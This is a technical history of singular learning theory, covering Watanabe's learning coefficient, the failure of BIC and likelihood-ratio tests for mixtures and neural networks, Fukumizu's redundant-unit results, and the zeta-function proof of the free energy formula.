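# A History of Singular Learning Theory, from Watanabe's Statistics to AI Alignment Research

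## Regular models, singular models and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that studies models in which many different parameter settings describe the same probability distribution. It uses algebraic geometry to predict how fast such models learn from data. These models include neural networks, mixture models (which treat a population as a blend of several simpler ones) and most other models with hidden parts. Sumio Watanabe founded the theory at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. Since about 2020, a group around the mathematician Daniel Murfet and the non-profit organisation Timaeus has applied it to neural networks as part of research on AI safety.

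Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters. This count is misleading for singular models, so singular learning theory uses a different number, the learning coefficient.

### The Bayesian setting

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w that consists of d real numbers. For example, a very small neural network might multiply an input x by a weight b, apply the S-shaped function tanh, and multiply the result by a second weight a, giving the output a·tanh(bx). If the observed value y equals this output plus normally distributed noise of variance 1, the network defines a statistical model with w = (a, b) and d = 2.

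The data X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws from a true distribution q(x), which the statistician does not know. If some parameter value reproduces q exactly, q is realizable by the model; if none does, it is unrealizable. A Bayesian statistician begins with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over the parameters that does not depend on the data, and updates it to the posterior:

p(w|data) = φ(w) · p(X₁|w) ··· p(Xₙ|w) / Zₙ

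The divisor Zₙ is the integral of the numerator over all parameters. It is also the probability that model and prior together give to the data. Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) · p(X₁|w) ··· p(Xₙ|w) dw

A lower free energy indicates a better model. The name comes from physics, where a formula of the same form describes systems at a fixed temperature. Older papers in the field use the term "stochastic complexity".

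To predict a new observation, the Bayesian averages p(x|w) over the posterior, which yields a predictive distribution p(x|data). The generalization error is its extra log loss on new data, compared with a forecaster who knows q:

Gₙ = ∫ q(x) · log [ q(x) / p(x|data) ] dx

On average, the generalization error equals the increase in free energy from n to n + 1 observations, minus the entropy of q, which is the part of the loss that no predictor can avoid. This holds because the ratio of Zₙ₊₁ to Zₙ is the probability that the Bayesian predictor gave to observation n + 1, so the free energy is the running total of the predictor's log losses over the data.

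### Regular models and Schwarz's criterion

Let L(w) be the average log loss of parameter w on data from q, and let w₀ be a parameter that minimizes it. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) is zero at the best parameters and positive everywhere else. Most of what follows depends on the shape of K near its zeros. A model is regular if K has a single zero and its matrix of second derivatives there is positive definite, meaning that K curves upward in every direction. Regularity depends on q as well as on the model.

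For regular models the free energy follows from an integral that a student can do by hand. Take the simplest bowl, where K is the sum of the squares of the d parameters. Leaving sampling noise aside, the free energy contains the negative logarithm of ∫ exp(−nK(w)) dw. This integral splits into d identical factors, each equal to √(π/n), and the negative logarithm of their product is (d/2) log n plus a constant. A bowl of another shape changes only the constant, and sampling noise adds only bounded terms. Hence

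Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + (d/2) log n + bounded terms,

where Lₙ is the average loss on the n observations. Moving from n to n + 1 observations raises (d/2) log n by about d/(2n), and that is the average generalization error. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, dates the proofs of these two facts to the years between 1920 and 1940.

The (d/2) log n term is the basis of a widely used rule for choosing between models. *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) proposed taking each model's maximum log-likelihood, subtracting ½ log n for every parameter, and choosing the model with the largest result. Statisticians now call this rule the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. It ignores the prior, which affects only the bounded remainder. An earlier rule by Hirotugu Akaike subtracts 1 per parameter whatever the sample size. BIC's penalty is larger than Akaike's from eight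 observations upward and is about 3.5 per parameter at 1,000 observations, so BIC tends to choose smaller models.

Schwarz proved his result for independent observations from an exponential family (a class that includes the normal and Poisson distributions), with candidate models that are flat subspaces of one parameter space. In such a family the second derivatives of the loss form a covariance matrix, which is positive definite. The proof uses this to bound the log-likelihood between two quadratic functions, a step that fails when the loss is not bowl-shaped.

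### How a model becomes singular

The earlier network a·tanh(bx) outputs zero for every x whenever a = 0 or b = 0. If the true function is zero, so that y is pure noise, the best parameters therefore fill two lines that cross at the origin of the (a, b) plane.

The Fisher information matrix detects the problem. Its entry for two parameters is the average, over data from the model, of the product of the derivatives of log p with respect to each. It measures how sharply the distribution changes as the parameters move, and at a parameter that reproduces q it coincides with the second-derivative matrix of K. For this network the entries are averages over x of products of two functions:

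- the derivative of the output with respect to a, which is tanh(bx);
- the derivative with respect to b, which is a·x / cosh²(bx).

When a = 0, the second function is zero for every x, so the matrix has a row and a column of zeros. When b = 0, the first function is zero for every x, with the same effect. At the origin all four entries are zero. In each case the determinant is zero and the matrix has no inverse. The bounded terms in the classical formula include half the logarithm of this determinant, which is minus infinity here, so the formula fails.

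The same singularities arise with functions other than tanh. In *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* (2002), Watanabe and Amari studied models of the form a·f(b, x) for any f that vanishes at b = 0. Every point with a = 0 or b = 0 is then a singularity. They also observed that in most learning machines the singularities correspond to smaller models inside the larger one. Here the smaller model is the network with no hidden unit, so a statistician who asks whether a network needs another unit is comparing models exactly where the classical formula fails.

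If the true function is instead 2·tanh(3x), two parameter settings reproduce it, (2, 3) and (−2, −3), and K curves upward in every direction around each. The model still meets the definition of singular because the best parameter is not unique, but having two such minima changes the free energy only by a constant. The serious cases are those in which K is flat in some direction at a best parameter. Watanabe lists neural networks, Bayesian networks, Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines among the models with such singularities.

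### The learning coefficient

Since there is no bowl to approximate, Watanabe's theory measures a volume instead. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the set of parameters whose excess loss K(w) is below ε. As ε shrinks to zero, so does V(ε), and for any K that is analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series) it does so in the form

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant C. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m, between 1 and d, is its multiplicity, and it matters only through the logarithm. A regular model gives the familiar value: the set where a bowl lies below ε is roughly a ball of radius √ε, the volume of a d-dimensional ball of that radius is proportional to ε^(d/2), and so λ = d/2 and m = 1.

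Two small cases show how λ and m behave. In both, let the prior be uniform between −1 and 1 for each parameter.

The first example has one parameter and K = w². The excess loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval with prior probability √ε. So λ = 1/2 and m = 1, as for any regular model with one parameter.

With two parameters and K = a²b², the excess loss is below ε when |ab| < √ε. This region is a star with four arms along the axes. At distance t from the centre, an arm has half-width √ε/t, and integrating this width along the arm produces a logarithm. The exact prior probability of the region is √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1.

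| Excess loss K | Prior probability that K < 0.01 | Prior probability that K < 0.0001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 10% | 1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| a² + b² | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | 33% | 5.6% | 1/2 | 2 |

At the finer tolerance, the volume of good parameters is roughly 700 times as large for the crossing lines as for the two-parameter bowl. The logarithm also makes λ hard to estimate from the volume at any one scale. For a²b² at ε = 0.0001, the ratio log V(ε) / log ε is about 0.31, well short of its limit of 0.5.

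The second case gives λ and m for the small network a·tanh(bx) when the true function is zero. The network's excess loss is then half the average of a²·tanh²(bx). For weights in a bounded range, this lies between two positive constant multiples of a²b². Constant multiples affect neither λ nor m, so the network has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

### What the coefficient determines

The volume controls the free energy for a simple reason. In the integral of exp(−nK(w)), parameters with K well above 1/n contribute almost nothing, and those with K below 1/n contribute close to their full prior weight. The integral is therefore about the size of V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. Watanabe's central theorem states that this survives the noise of real samples:

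Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms

So λ replaces the d/2 in the classical formula, and a smaller λ means a lower free energy. In the lecture slides *Singular learning theory*, Pepin Lehalleur (2024) suggests reading λ as half of an effective number of parameters. The network a·tanh(bx) has two parameters, but at the zero function it behaves, up to the log log term, like a model with one. With 1,000 observations, BIC's penalty for the two parameters is 6.9. The singular formula gives 3.45 − 1.93, or about 1.5, leaving the bounded terms aside. BIC therefore penalizes the larger model too heavily.

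The average generalization error is λ/n plus smaller terms, because it equals the average increase in free energy from one more observation. For the network at the zero function, the leading term is 1/(2n), half the regular value of 1/n. If the prior is positive at the best parameters, λ is at most d/2, so singularities never increase a Bayesian predictor's average error to leading order, and they usually reduce it.

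This advantage holds when predictions are averaged over the posterior, but it can become a disadvantage when a statistician uses only the best-fitting parameter. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) shows that, under a mild condition, the excess loss of the maximum likelihood estimate is 1/(2n) times the largest squared value that a random fluctuation reaches on the set of best parameters. The fluctuation can reach a higher maximum on a larger set, so maximum likelihood fits the noise more closely and predicts worse.

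Free energy and generalization error also do not always select the same model. Watanabe and Amari considered a true function so close to zero that its distance from the singular set, measured by K, is c/n. In large samples, the free energy is lower for the zero function for every constant c. But the zero function has an error of c/n, so the bigger model predicts better once c is large enough.

### Resolution of singularities

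For a²b², an elementary integral gives λ. For most models, K is a complicated function whose zeros cross and touch in many ways, and the general tool is a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of variables after which K is, near every point, a product of even powers of the new variables, up to a positive factor. This substitution rescales volume, and the theorem ensures that the scaling factor, multiplied by the prior, is also a product of powers. Each variable u then appears as u^(2k) in K and as u^h in the volume factor, and contributes the ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The learning coefficient λ is the smallest of these ratios over all variables and all patches of the new space. The multiplicity m is the largest number of variables in a single patch that attain this minimum. All such changes of variables give the same λ and m. Algebraic geometers had independently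 studied λ under the name "real log canonical threshold".

The function a²b² is already a product of even powers, with h = 0 for both variables, so each variable contributes 1/2 and the tie gives m = 2. The function a² + b² needs a change of variables. Setting a = u and b = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²), with volume factor u, so u contributes (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the classical value d/2. This substitution is a blow-up, which replaces the origin with the set of all directions through it. Hironaka's procedure repeats such steps.

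Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* (1999) applied the procedure to a network with two hidden units and four weights, again with zero as the true function. After the substitution, one of the new variables appears to the sixth power in K and to the third power in the volume factor, so its ratio is (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3. This is the smallest ratio, so λ = 2/3, with m = 1. A regular model with four weights would have λ = 2. The effective number of parameters is 4/3, which is not a whole number and so cannot be a count of weights. It is also less than twice the value for one unit, because two units can cancel each other, which adds settings at which the output is zero.

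Each of these values holds for one particular true distribution. The single-unit network has λ = 1/2 if the truth is the zero function and λ = 1 if it is 2·tanh(3x). λ also depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, vanishes at the singularities, and Watanabe notes that λ is then at least d/2. If the true distribution is unrealizable and the model is singular, the free energy formula needs a further condition and can fail without it. Since q is unknown in practice, Pepin Lehalleur concludes that one can almost never know the exact value of λ for a real problem. One can calculate it for an assumed truth or estimate it from data. For trained networks, researchers now estimate the local learning coefficient, a version of λ for the region around a single parameter. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023)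 presents it as a complexity measure for deep neural networks.

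## Early findings that standard theory fails for mixtures and neural networks, 1985 to 1998

Statisticians ran into the crossing lines of the previous section before engineers did in neural networks. They were trying to tell whether a sample comes from one population or from a mixture of two. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio test, in which a researcher fits both models by maximum likelihood and doubles the difference between their log-likelihoods. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that for regular models, when the smaller model is true, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. The distribution does not otherwise depend on the model, so one table of critical values works for every such test.

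### One normal component or two

The simplest version compares the standard normal density φ(x) with the mixture (1 − p)·φ(x) + p·φ(x − t), in which a share p of the population has mean t instead of 0. The mixture has two extra parameters, p and t, and equals the standard normal whenever either is 0. The parameters that give the standard normal therefore form two crossing lines, as do those that make the network a·tanh(bx) zero everywhere. Wilks's proof requires a single best parameter, so it does not apply.

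Researchers first looked for the correct distribution by simulation, assuming that a fixed one existed. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (Shi and Drton, 2024) recounts that John Wolfe proposed a chi-squared distribution with doubled degrees of freedom in 1971. John Hartigan guessed in 1977 that the correct distribution lay between two neighbouring chi-squared distributions, and Brian Everitt rejected that guess in 1981 after further simulations.

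In 1985 Hartigan showed that the likelihood ratio statistic has no limiting distribution if t can be any real number. *On a surprising behavior of the likelihood ratio test* (Zhang and Volgushev, 2025) describes his argument, which considers a finite set of possible means. When t is fixed, p is the only unknown, and in large samples the statistic behaves like the square of a standard normal variable U(t), or like zero when U(t) is negative, because p cannot be negative. U(t) measures how strongly the sample suggests a small extra group with mean t. When t is unknown too, the statistic is the largest of these values over all t.

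For means well away from zero, the correlation between U(s) and U(t) is about exp(−(s − t)²/2), which is 0.61 for means one unit apart and 0.01 for means three units apart. Hartigan took K widely separated means, which give K almost independent variables. The statistic is at least as large as the largest of their squares, which grows without limit as K increases. Since the real line has room for any number of widely separated means, the statistic eventually exceeds every fixed bound.

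The statistic grows extremely slowly. The largest of m independent standard normal variables is about √(2 log m). In a sample of size n, only means up to about √((log n)/2) in absolute value matter, because U(t) stays small beyond that. The number of nearly independent variables in this range is proportional to √(log n), so the largest square is about 2 log √(log n), or log log n. Hartigan conjectured this rate. Bickel and Chernoff proved it in 1993 for a quadratic approximation to the statistic, and Liu and Shao completed the proof for the statistic itself in 2004.

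Liu and Shao's limit law puts the correct 5% critical value at about log log n + 2.96, which is 4.9 for 1,000 observations and 5.6 for a million. The chi-squared table for two degrees of freedom gives 5.99, which the correct value reaches only near a billion observations. A researcher who used the table would therefore have rejected the hypothesis of a single population somewhat too rarely. Because the correct value grows so slowly, the simulations of the 1970s could hardly have revealed the divergence. The practical error is modest in this small example, but the theoretical problem is more serious because the chi-squared law no longer justifies any critical value, and the error may be larger in other models.

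The divergence depends on leaving t unbounded. In the same conference volume as Hartigan's paper, Ghosh and Sen gave a correct limit law under the assumption that the two means are bounded and at least a fixed distance apart. Later authors, including Dacunha-Castelle and Gassiat in 1997, removed the separation condition. The limit is then the largest value of a random process over the allowed range, so the critical value depends on the range the researcher chose. Zhang and Volgushev show that the statistic diverges even when all the means lie in a bounded interval, if the alternative allows any mixture of normal distributions and the true distribution is itself a mixture of infinitely many.

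### Choosing the number of hidden units

By the early 1990s engineers were asking a similar question about neural networks, namely how many hidden units a problem needs. Akaike's criterion seemed to offer an answer. When a regular model with d parameters is fitted to n examples, its average loss is about d/(2n) lower than the best parameter's on the training data and about d/(2n) higher on new data. The training loss therefore underestimates the loss on new data by about d/n, which is the source of Akaike's penalty of 1 per parameter. Both d/(2n) estimates use a quadratic approximation to the loss around a single best parameter.

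In *Network Information Criterion* (1994), Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari generalized Akaike's method to networks that cannot reproduce the true function exactly. Their criterion replaces the parameter count with a measure of the network's complexity, which equals the parameter count in Akaike's original setting.

Hagiwara, Toda and Usui had already objected to this kind of reasoning in a 1993 conference paper about using Akaike's criterion to choose the size of a layered network. Akaike's argument relies on the inverse of an information matrix, which may not exist for a layered network. The objection also applies to the 1994 criterion. In *Upper bound of the expected training error of neural network regression* (2001), Hagiwara, Hayasaka and colleagues note that the expansion behind the 1994 criterion is invalid if the target function belongs to the family of networks under study.

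Given that proviso, defenders of such criteria can point out that real target functions are rarely exact copies of a small network, and that the 1994 criterion was designed for targets outside the family. But a researcher who compares networks of different sizes wants to know whether the extra units are unnecessary, and if they are, the true function lies at least approximately in the smaller family. If the target is only slightly outside the smaller family, the problem largely remains at realistic sample sizes, as the case of a true function at distance c/n from the singular set illustrated.

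Some years later, Fukumizu generalized Hartigan's argument in *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*. He studied networks with one input and hidden units of the form b·tanh(ax + c), with no bound on the weights. If the model has at least one more unit than the true function needs, the probability that fitting noise raises the log-likelihood by more than any fixed number tends to 1 as the sample grows. Akaike's criterion subtracts only 3 from the log-likelihood for a unit's three weights, so in large samples it will almost always select a model with an unnecessary unit.

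The gain is even larger with two superfluous units. Two steep tanh steps of opposite sign make a bump over any chosen interval of inputs. Fukumizu divided the inputs into a number of intervals that grows like a small power of n, and each interval gives a nearly independent chance to fit noise. The largest gain among them is of order log n, compared with log log n for Hartigan's mixture. More exactly, the gain is at least δ log n, for some positive constant δ, with a probability that does not vanish as n grows. The Bayesian information criterion's penalty for the six extra weights is 3 log n. Fukumizu's result gives only a lower bound on the gain, so it does not settle whether that penalty is enough.

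### Redundant units and the Fisher information matrix

Fukumizu had come to these networks through a practical difficulty with active learning, in which the experimenter chooses the training inputs to make the final error small. In 1994 he and Watanabe had proposed a method that predicts this error from a formula containing the trace of I·J⁻¹, where I is the Fisher information matrix for the inputs the network will receive in use and J is the matrix for the training inputs. The trace equals the number of parameters when the two sets of inputs have the same distribution. The difficulty was that the formula is undefined when J has no inverse.

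Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, worked out exactly when this happens for networks with one layer of sigmoid hidden units. He gave a sketch of the proof there and announced the full version for a 1996 journal article. If the training inputs have a continuous density that is positive everywhere, J is singular if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- some hidden unit has all its input weights equal to zero, so its output is constant and duplicates the network's bias term;
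- some hidden unit has all its output weights equal to zero, so it contributes nothing;
- two hidden units have the same input weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones, so that one of them can do the work of both.

The Fisher information matrix is singular exactly when the network has a redundant unit. A redundant unit makes the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters linearly dependent, which makes the matrix singular. To prove the converse, Fukumizu supposed that some linear combination of the derivatives is zero for every input, and then let the input take complex values. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)) becomes infinite at odd multiples of πi. If no unit is redundant, one can choose a direction in input space along which different units become infinite at different points. The units then cannot cancel each other's infinities, so every coefficient in the combination must be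 zero.

All three conditions are equations between weights, so the parameters that satisfy them have zero volume, and a network with random weights will almost never meet them. The theorem still matters when a smaller network can compute the true function, because every parameter of the larger network that reproduces that function then has a redundant unit and a singular Fisher matrix.

Fukumizu's remedy was to remove redundant hidden units during training, by deleting or merging them whenever this changes the network's output by less than A/N in mean square, where N is the number of examples and A is a small constant. In a test on a network with three hidden units when one was sufficient, the active method gave lower errors, averaged over 30 training runs, than training on randomly drawn inputs. It also reduced errors in a second experiment, with seven hidden units and a target that no such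 network can match exactly. The theory requires A to be sufficiently small but does not specify its value. The procedure keeps the classical formula usable by steering the network away from singular parameters, so it does not explain learning at those parameters.

### Learning curves from statistical physics

The likelihood ratio test and Akaike's criterion both start from the single best-fitting parameter. Physicists who studied neural networks around 1990 worked instead with a distribution over all parameters. In *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990), Esther Levin, Naftali Tishby and Sara Solla required that minimizing a network's training error be equivalent to maximizing a likelihood, which led them to a Gibbs distribution over all networks of a given architecture. In physics, a Gibbs distribution describes a system at a fixed temperature,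 whose states become exponentially less probable as their energy rises. Here each state is a setting of the weights, and the training error corresponds to the energy.

The analogy between statistical mechanics and Bayesian statistics is exact. Watanabe (2024) sets it out for physicists in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*. Minus the log-likelihood corresponds to the energy, the data to random interactions between particles, the posterior to the equilibrium state, and the probability of the data, Zₙ, to the partition function. The inverse temperature, β, multiplies the energy. Setting β = 1 gives Bayesian inference, and letting β go to infinity gives maximum likelihood.

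With this description, Levin, Tishby and Solla could calculate the probability that a trained network predicts a new, independent example correctly. This probability correlated highly with how well the networks generalized outside the training set. In Bayesian terms it is the ratio Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ, which underlies the relation from the previous section that, up to the entropy term, the average generalization error is the increase in free energy from one more example. This relation requires neither a bowl-shaped loss nor an inverse matrix, so it still holds when a network has redundant units. Anyone who knows how the free energy grows with n can obtain the learning curve by taking differences.

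Other work of the time described the learning curve, which shows how generalization error changes with the number of training examples, n. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* that the error eventually falls in proportion to 1/n if the training error varies smoothly with the weights. Networks with discrete weights could instead jump to perfect generalization. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari studied learning curves with the asymptotic methods of classical statistics. The 1/n rate does not distinguish regular models from singular ones, because their curves differ only in the constant that multiplies 1/n.

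Physicists also could not carry over their usual way of calculating a free energy, which is to take the limit of infinite system size. Watanabe notes that this limit exists for homogeneous learning machines, such as one whose output is the inner product of the input and the weights. It may not exist for a layered network with complicated singularities.

### Watanabe's work before algebraic geometry

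In *An Optimization Method of Layered Neural Networks* (1993), Watanabe proposed finding the best network size and weights in a single optimization. Gradient methods cannot minimize an ordinary information criterion because it depends on the number of parameters, which changes in jumps. Watanabe replaced the criterion with a differentiable function of the weights, then gradually changed this function back into the ordinary criterion during the minimization. The method therefore still relied on the ordinary criterion. A search for the smallest adequate network also tends to push superfluous weights towards zero, and a hidden unit whose output weights are all zero meets one of Fukumizu's conditions for a singular matrix.

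In his 1994 paper with Fukumizu on the arrangement of training data, Watanabe had encountered the same obstacle because the Fisher information matrix had no inverse. He also had a lasting interest in mathematical physics. He dedicated his 2024 review to the memory of Huzihiro Araki, who had introduced algebraic methods into statistical mechanics and quantum field theory in the 1960s.

By the late 1990s, researchers knew that the classical formulas fail when a model has more components or hidden units than the true distribution needs, and for networks they knew exactly which parameters cause the failure. They had no general replacement. Fukumizu (1999), in *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases*, still described the behaviour of maximum likelihood in such networks as largely unknown. On the Bayesian side, the relation between free energy and generalization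 error had reduced the problem to calculating how the free energy grows with sample size when the loss is not approximately a quadratic bowl near its minimum. Watanabe solved this with algebraic geometry between 1998 and 2001.

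## Watanabe's first proofs, 1998 to 2001

Watanabe came to algebraic geometry through a signal processing project on models that approximate sound and image data with adjustable basis functions. These models include layered neural networks. In his *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, Watanabe wrote that existing statistical methods could not determine how accurately such models recover a function from noisy data. He had found a way to calculate the error exactly with algebraic analysis, which studies differential equations by algebraic means.

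Watanabe's earliest paper on the subject appeared in Japanese in 1998, in the transactions of Japan's Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers. An English version followed in 2000. The paper dealt with the generalization error of layered models. His later papers rely on it for the facts that the posterior of a singular model does not approach a normal distribution and that, close to a best parameter, one can replace the loss of a small network with a polynomial.

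Watanabe moved to a general formula in *Algebraic analysis for neural network learning* (1999), which expressed λ and m in terms of the b-function, a polynomial from algebraic analysis. In a paper for that year's conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory, he used the b-function to prove the free energy formula and added a method for calculating λ with Hironaka's theorem. His paper that year for the machine learning conference NeurIPS gave the theorem, its proof and a worked example in seven pages. His *1999 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* presented the method for calculating λ as a new technique in applied mathematics.

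Watanabe's NeurIPS paper of the following year, *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, extended the results to true distributions outside the model and compared two choices of prior. His 35-page journal article *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001) presented the theory at full length. In his *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, he wrote that he had started this line of research himself and had not imported it from abroad.

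### The free energy theorem

The theorem concerns the average free energy over all samples of size n. Let F(n) be this average minus n times the entropy of q, so that F(n + 1) − F(n) is exactly the average generalization error. Watanabe assumed in the 1999 NeurIPS paper that some parameter reproduces q, and also that:

- the prior is infinitely differentiable and is zero outside a bounded region;
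- the log loss, log q(x) − log p(x|w), is continuous in x and analytic in w;
- the power series of the log loss in w converges within a distance that stays above some fixed positive number for all x and w.

Then there are a positive rational number λ, a whole number m and a constant C such that, for every n from 2 upward,

|F(n) − λ log n + (m − 1) log log n| < C.

The convergence condition is easy to overlook and excludes many cases. The function tanh(bx) becomes infinite at the complex value b = iπ/(2x), so its power series around b = 0 converges only for |b| below π/(2|x|). If the inputs x are unbounded, this bound shrinks to zero, so Watanabe's example uses inputs from a bounded range.

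The normal mixture of the previous section fails the same convergence condition. When the truth is the standard normal, its log loss is −log(1 − p + p·exp(tx − t²/2)). At p = 1/2 the power series in t converges only up to about π/|x|, and normal data are unbounded, so no single radius works for every x. Watanabe remarks that the upper bound on F(n) needs neither the convergence condition nor the smooth, bounded prior. So for this mixture the 1999 paper proves that the free energy is no higher than the formula, which is the bound needed to show an advantage over regular models. Networks of rectified linear units, which output the larger of 0 and their input, fail the analyticity condition because that function has a corner at 0.

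### The upper bound and the zeta function

Let Kₙ(w) be the average excess loss of w on the n observations. It fluctuates around K(w), and F(n) is the average of −log ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw. Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a convex function to the function of an average, allows Watanabe to replace Kₙ by K:

F(n) ≤ F₀(n), where F₀(n) = −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

Sampling noise can therefore only lower the average free energy. In a regular model, the reduction is d/2, regardless of n.

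The remaining task is to find how F₀(n) grows, and this involves no randomness. Let ρ(t) be the rate at which the prior volume V(t) grows with t, so that ρ(t)dt is the prior probability of a loss between t and t + dt. Then F₀(n) = −log ∫ exp(−nt) ρ(t) dt, and anyone who knows ρ near t = 0 knows F₀ for large n. To find ρ, Watanabe introduced the zeta function of the model:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw = ∫ t^z ρ(t) dt

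Here z is a complex number, and the integral converges when its real part is positive. As z moves left past zero, K(w)^z grows near the best parameters. If ρ(t) behaves like t^(λ−1) for small t, the integral first diverges at z = −λ. A logarithm in ρ makes that divergence more severe.

The case K = a²b², with a uniform prior between −1 and 1 for each parameter, shows this in closed form. The integral over each parameter gives 1/(2z + 1), so ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)². This function has a pole of order 2 at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as in the volume calculation.

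For a general K nobody can evaluate the integral, and one must show that ζ(z) makes sense to the left of zero at all. Watanabe used a theorem that he credits to Sato, Bernstein, Björk and Kashiwara. For any analytic K there exist a differential operator D, which may depend on z, and a polynomial b(z) such that

D K(w)^(z+1) = b(z) K(w)^z.

The zeros of the b-function b(z) are negative rational numbers. For the bowl K = w₁² + … + w_d², the operator is the sum of the second derivatives in each parameter. Applying it to K^(z+1) gives 4(z + 1)(z + d/2) K^z, so the b-function is (z + 1)(z + d/2), apart from the factor 4.

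With this identity one can write K^z in the zeta function as D K^(z+1) divided by b(z), and then integrate by parts to move the derivatives onto the prior:

ζ(z) = (1/b(z)) ∫ K(w)^(z+1) D*φ(w) dw

Integration by parts turns the operator D into D*. The new integral converges as far left as z = −1, one unit further than before. Each repetition extends the function another unit to the left and differentiates the prior again, so the theorem requires a prior with infinitely many derivatives. The extended function can be infinite only at zeros of b(z) and at points a whole number of units to their left. These are all negative rational numbers, so λ is rational.

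The zeros of b(z) are only candidates for poles. For the bowl with three parameters they are −1 and −3/2. At z = −1 the integral above reduces to the integral of the prior's second derivatives, which is zero, and this cancels the division by zero. The largest pole is therefore −3/2 and λ = 3/2, the regular value, although the largest zero of the b-function is −1. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi, who later calculated λ for many models, notes that the largest zero of the b-function gives the log canonical threshold over the complex numbers, whereas the parameters in statistics are real. The theorem in the 1999 NeurIPS paper avoids the difficulty by defining −λ as the largest pole of the zeta function and m as its order.

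From the poles Watanabe worked back to ρ(t) by an inverse transform. The largest pole fixes the leading term for small t, which is a constant times t^(λ−1) · (−log t)^(m−1). For a²b² the exact result is ρ(t) = ¼ · t^(−1/2) · log(1/t). Substituting t = s/n in the integral for F₀(n) takes out the factor n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and the negative logarithm is

F₀(n) = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms.

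### The lower bound

To complete the proof Watanabe had to show that noise cannot lower the free energy by more than a constant. He measured the noise relative to the square root of the loss:

A = the largest value over all w of √n · |Kₙ(w) − K(w)| / √K(w)

By this definition nKₙ is at least nK − A√(nK). Since a product is at most half the sum of the two squares, A√(nK) is at most ½(A² + nK), and so

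nKₙ(w) ≥ ½nK(w) − ½A².

Putting this into the free energy integral gives F(n) ≥ F₀(n/2) minus half the average of A². Halving the sample size lowers λ log n by the constant λ log 2. If the average of A² stays bounded as n grows, the lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, and the theorem follows.

Near a best parameter, the numerator and denominator of A both approach zero, so it is not obvious that the ratio stays finite. In a regular model, one could show this using the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. Watanabe instead expanded the log loss near a best parameter as a finite sum of products g(w)·f(x, w), where the factors g vanish at that parameter and the factors f are linearly independent functions of x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the noise is at most √(sum of g²) times a bounded quantity. K is at least a constant multiple of the sum of g², because linearly independent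 functions have a positive definite matrix of average products. The factors g therefore cancel from the bound on the ratio, which stays finite.

The network a·tanh(bx) needs only one such product, ab. When the true function is zero, the network's log loss relative to the truth is −y·a·tanh(bx) + ½a²·tanh²(bx). This equals ab times a function that tends to −xy as a and b go to zero. The average of (xy)² is positive, even though every entry of the Fisher information matrix is zero at a = b = 0. In effect, Watanabe treats ab as the only parameter that can be detected from the data.

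### How resolution makes λ computable

The b-function guarantees that λ exists, and Hironaka's theorem provides a way to find it. A change of variables w = g(u) leaves ζ(z) unchanged if the prior is multiplied by the corresponding volume factor. After Hironaka's substitution, the zeta function splits into integrals over one variable at a time. Michael Atiyah had used resolution this way in a 1970 paper on the division of distributions. Where a variable u appears as u^(2k) in K and u^h in the volume factor, its integral is proportional to 1/(2kz + h + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). The largest pole over all variables and patches therefore corresponds to the smallest ratio (h + 1)/(2k), which is λ by the rule given earlier.

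λ never exceeds d/2 when the prior is positive at the best parameters. K is never negative and is zero at a best parameter, so its first derivatives vanish there and K lies below some quadratic bowl near that point. The prior volume where K is less than ε is therefore at least as large as it would be for the bowl, for which λ is d/2.

Watanabe's example is the network with two hidden units, a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), when the true function is zero. Its output has the power series

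(ab + cd)x − ⅓(ab³ + cd³)x³ + …

Every later coefficient is a combination of the two shown. Near the origin K therefore lies between two positive multiples of (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)², the polynomial from the 1998 paper. The four new variables r, s, u and v come from the substitution

a = r, b = s³v − suv, c = ruv, d = s.

Then ab + cd = rs³v, because the terms rsuv cancel. The other expression, ab³ + cd³, also contains the factor rs³v, and the polynomial becomes

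r² · s⁶ · v² · {1 + [u + v²(s² − u)³]²}.

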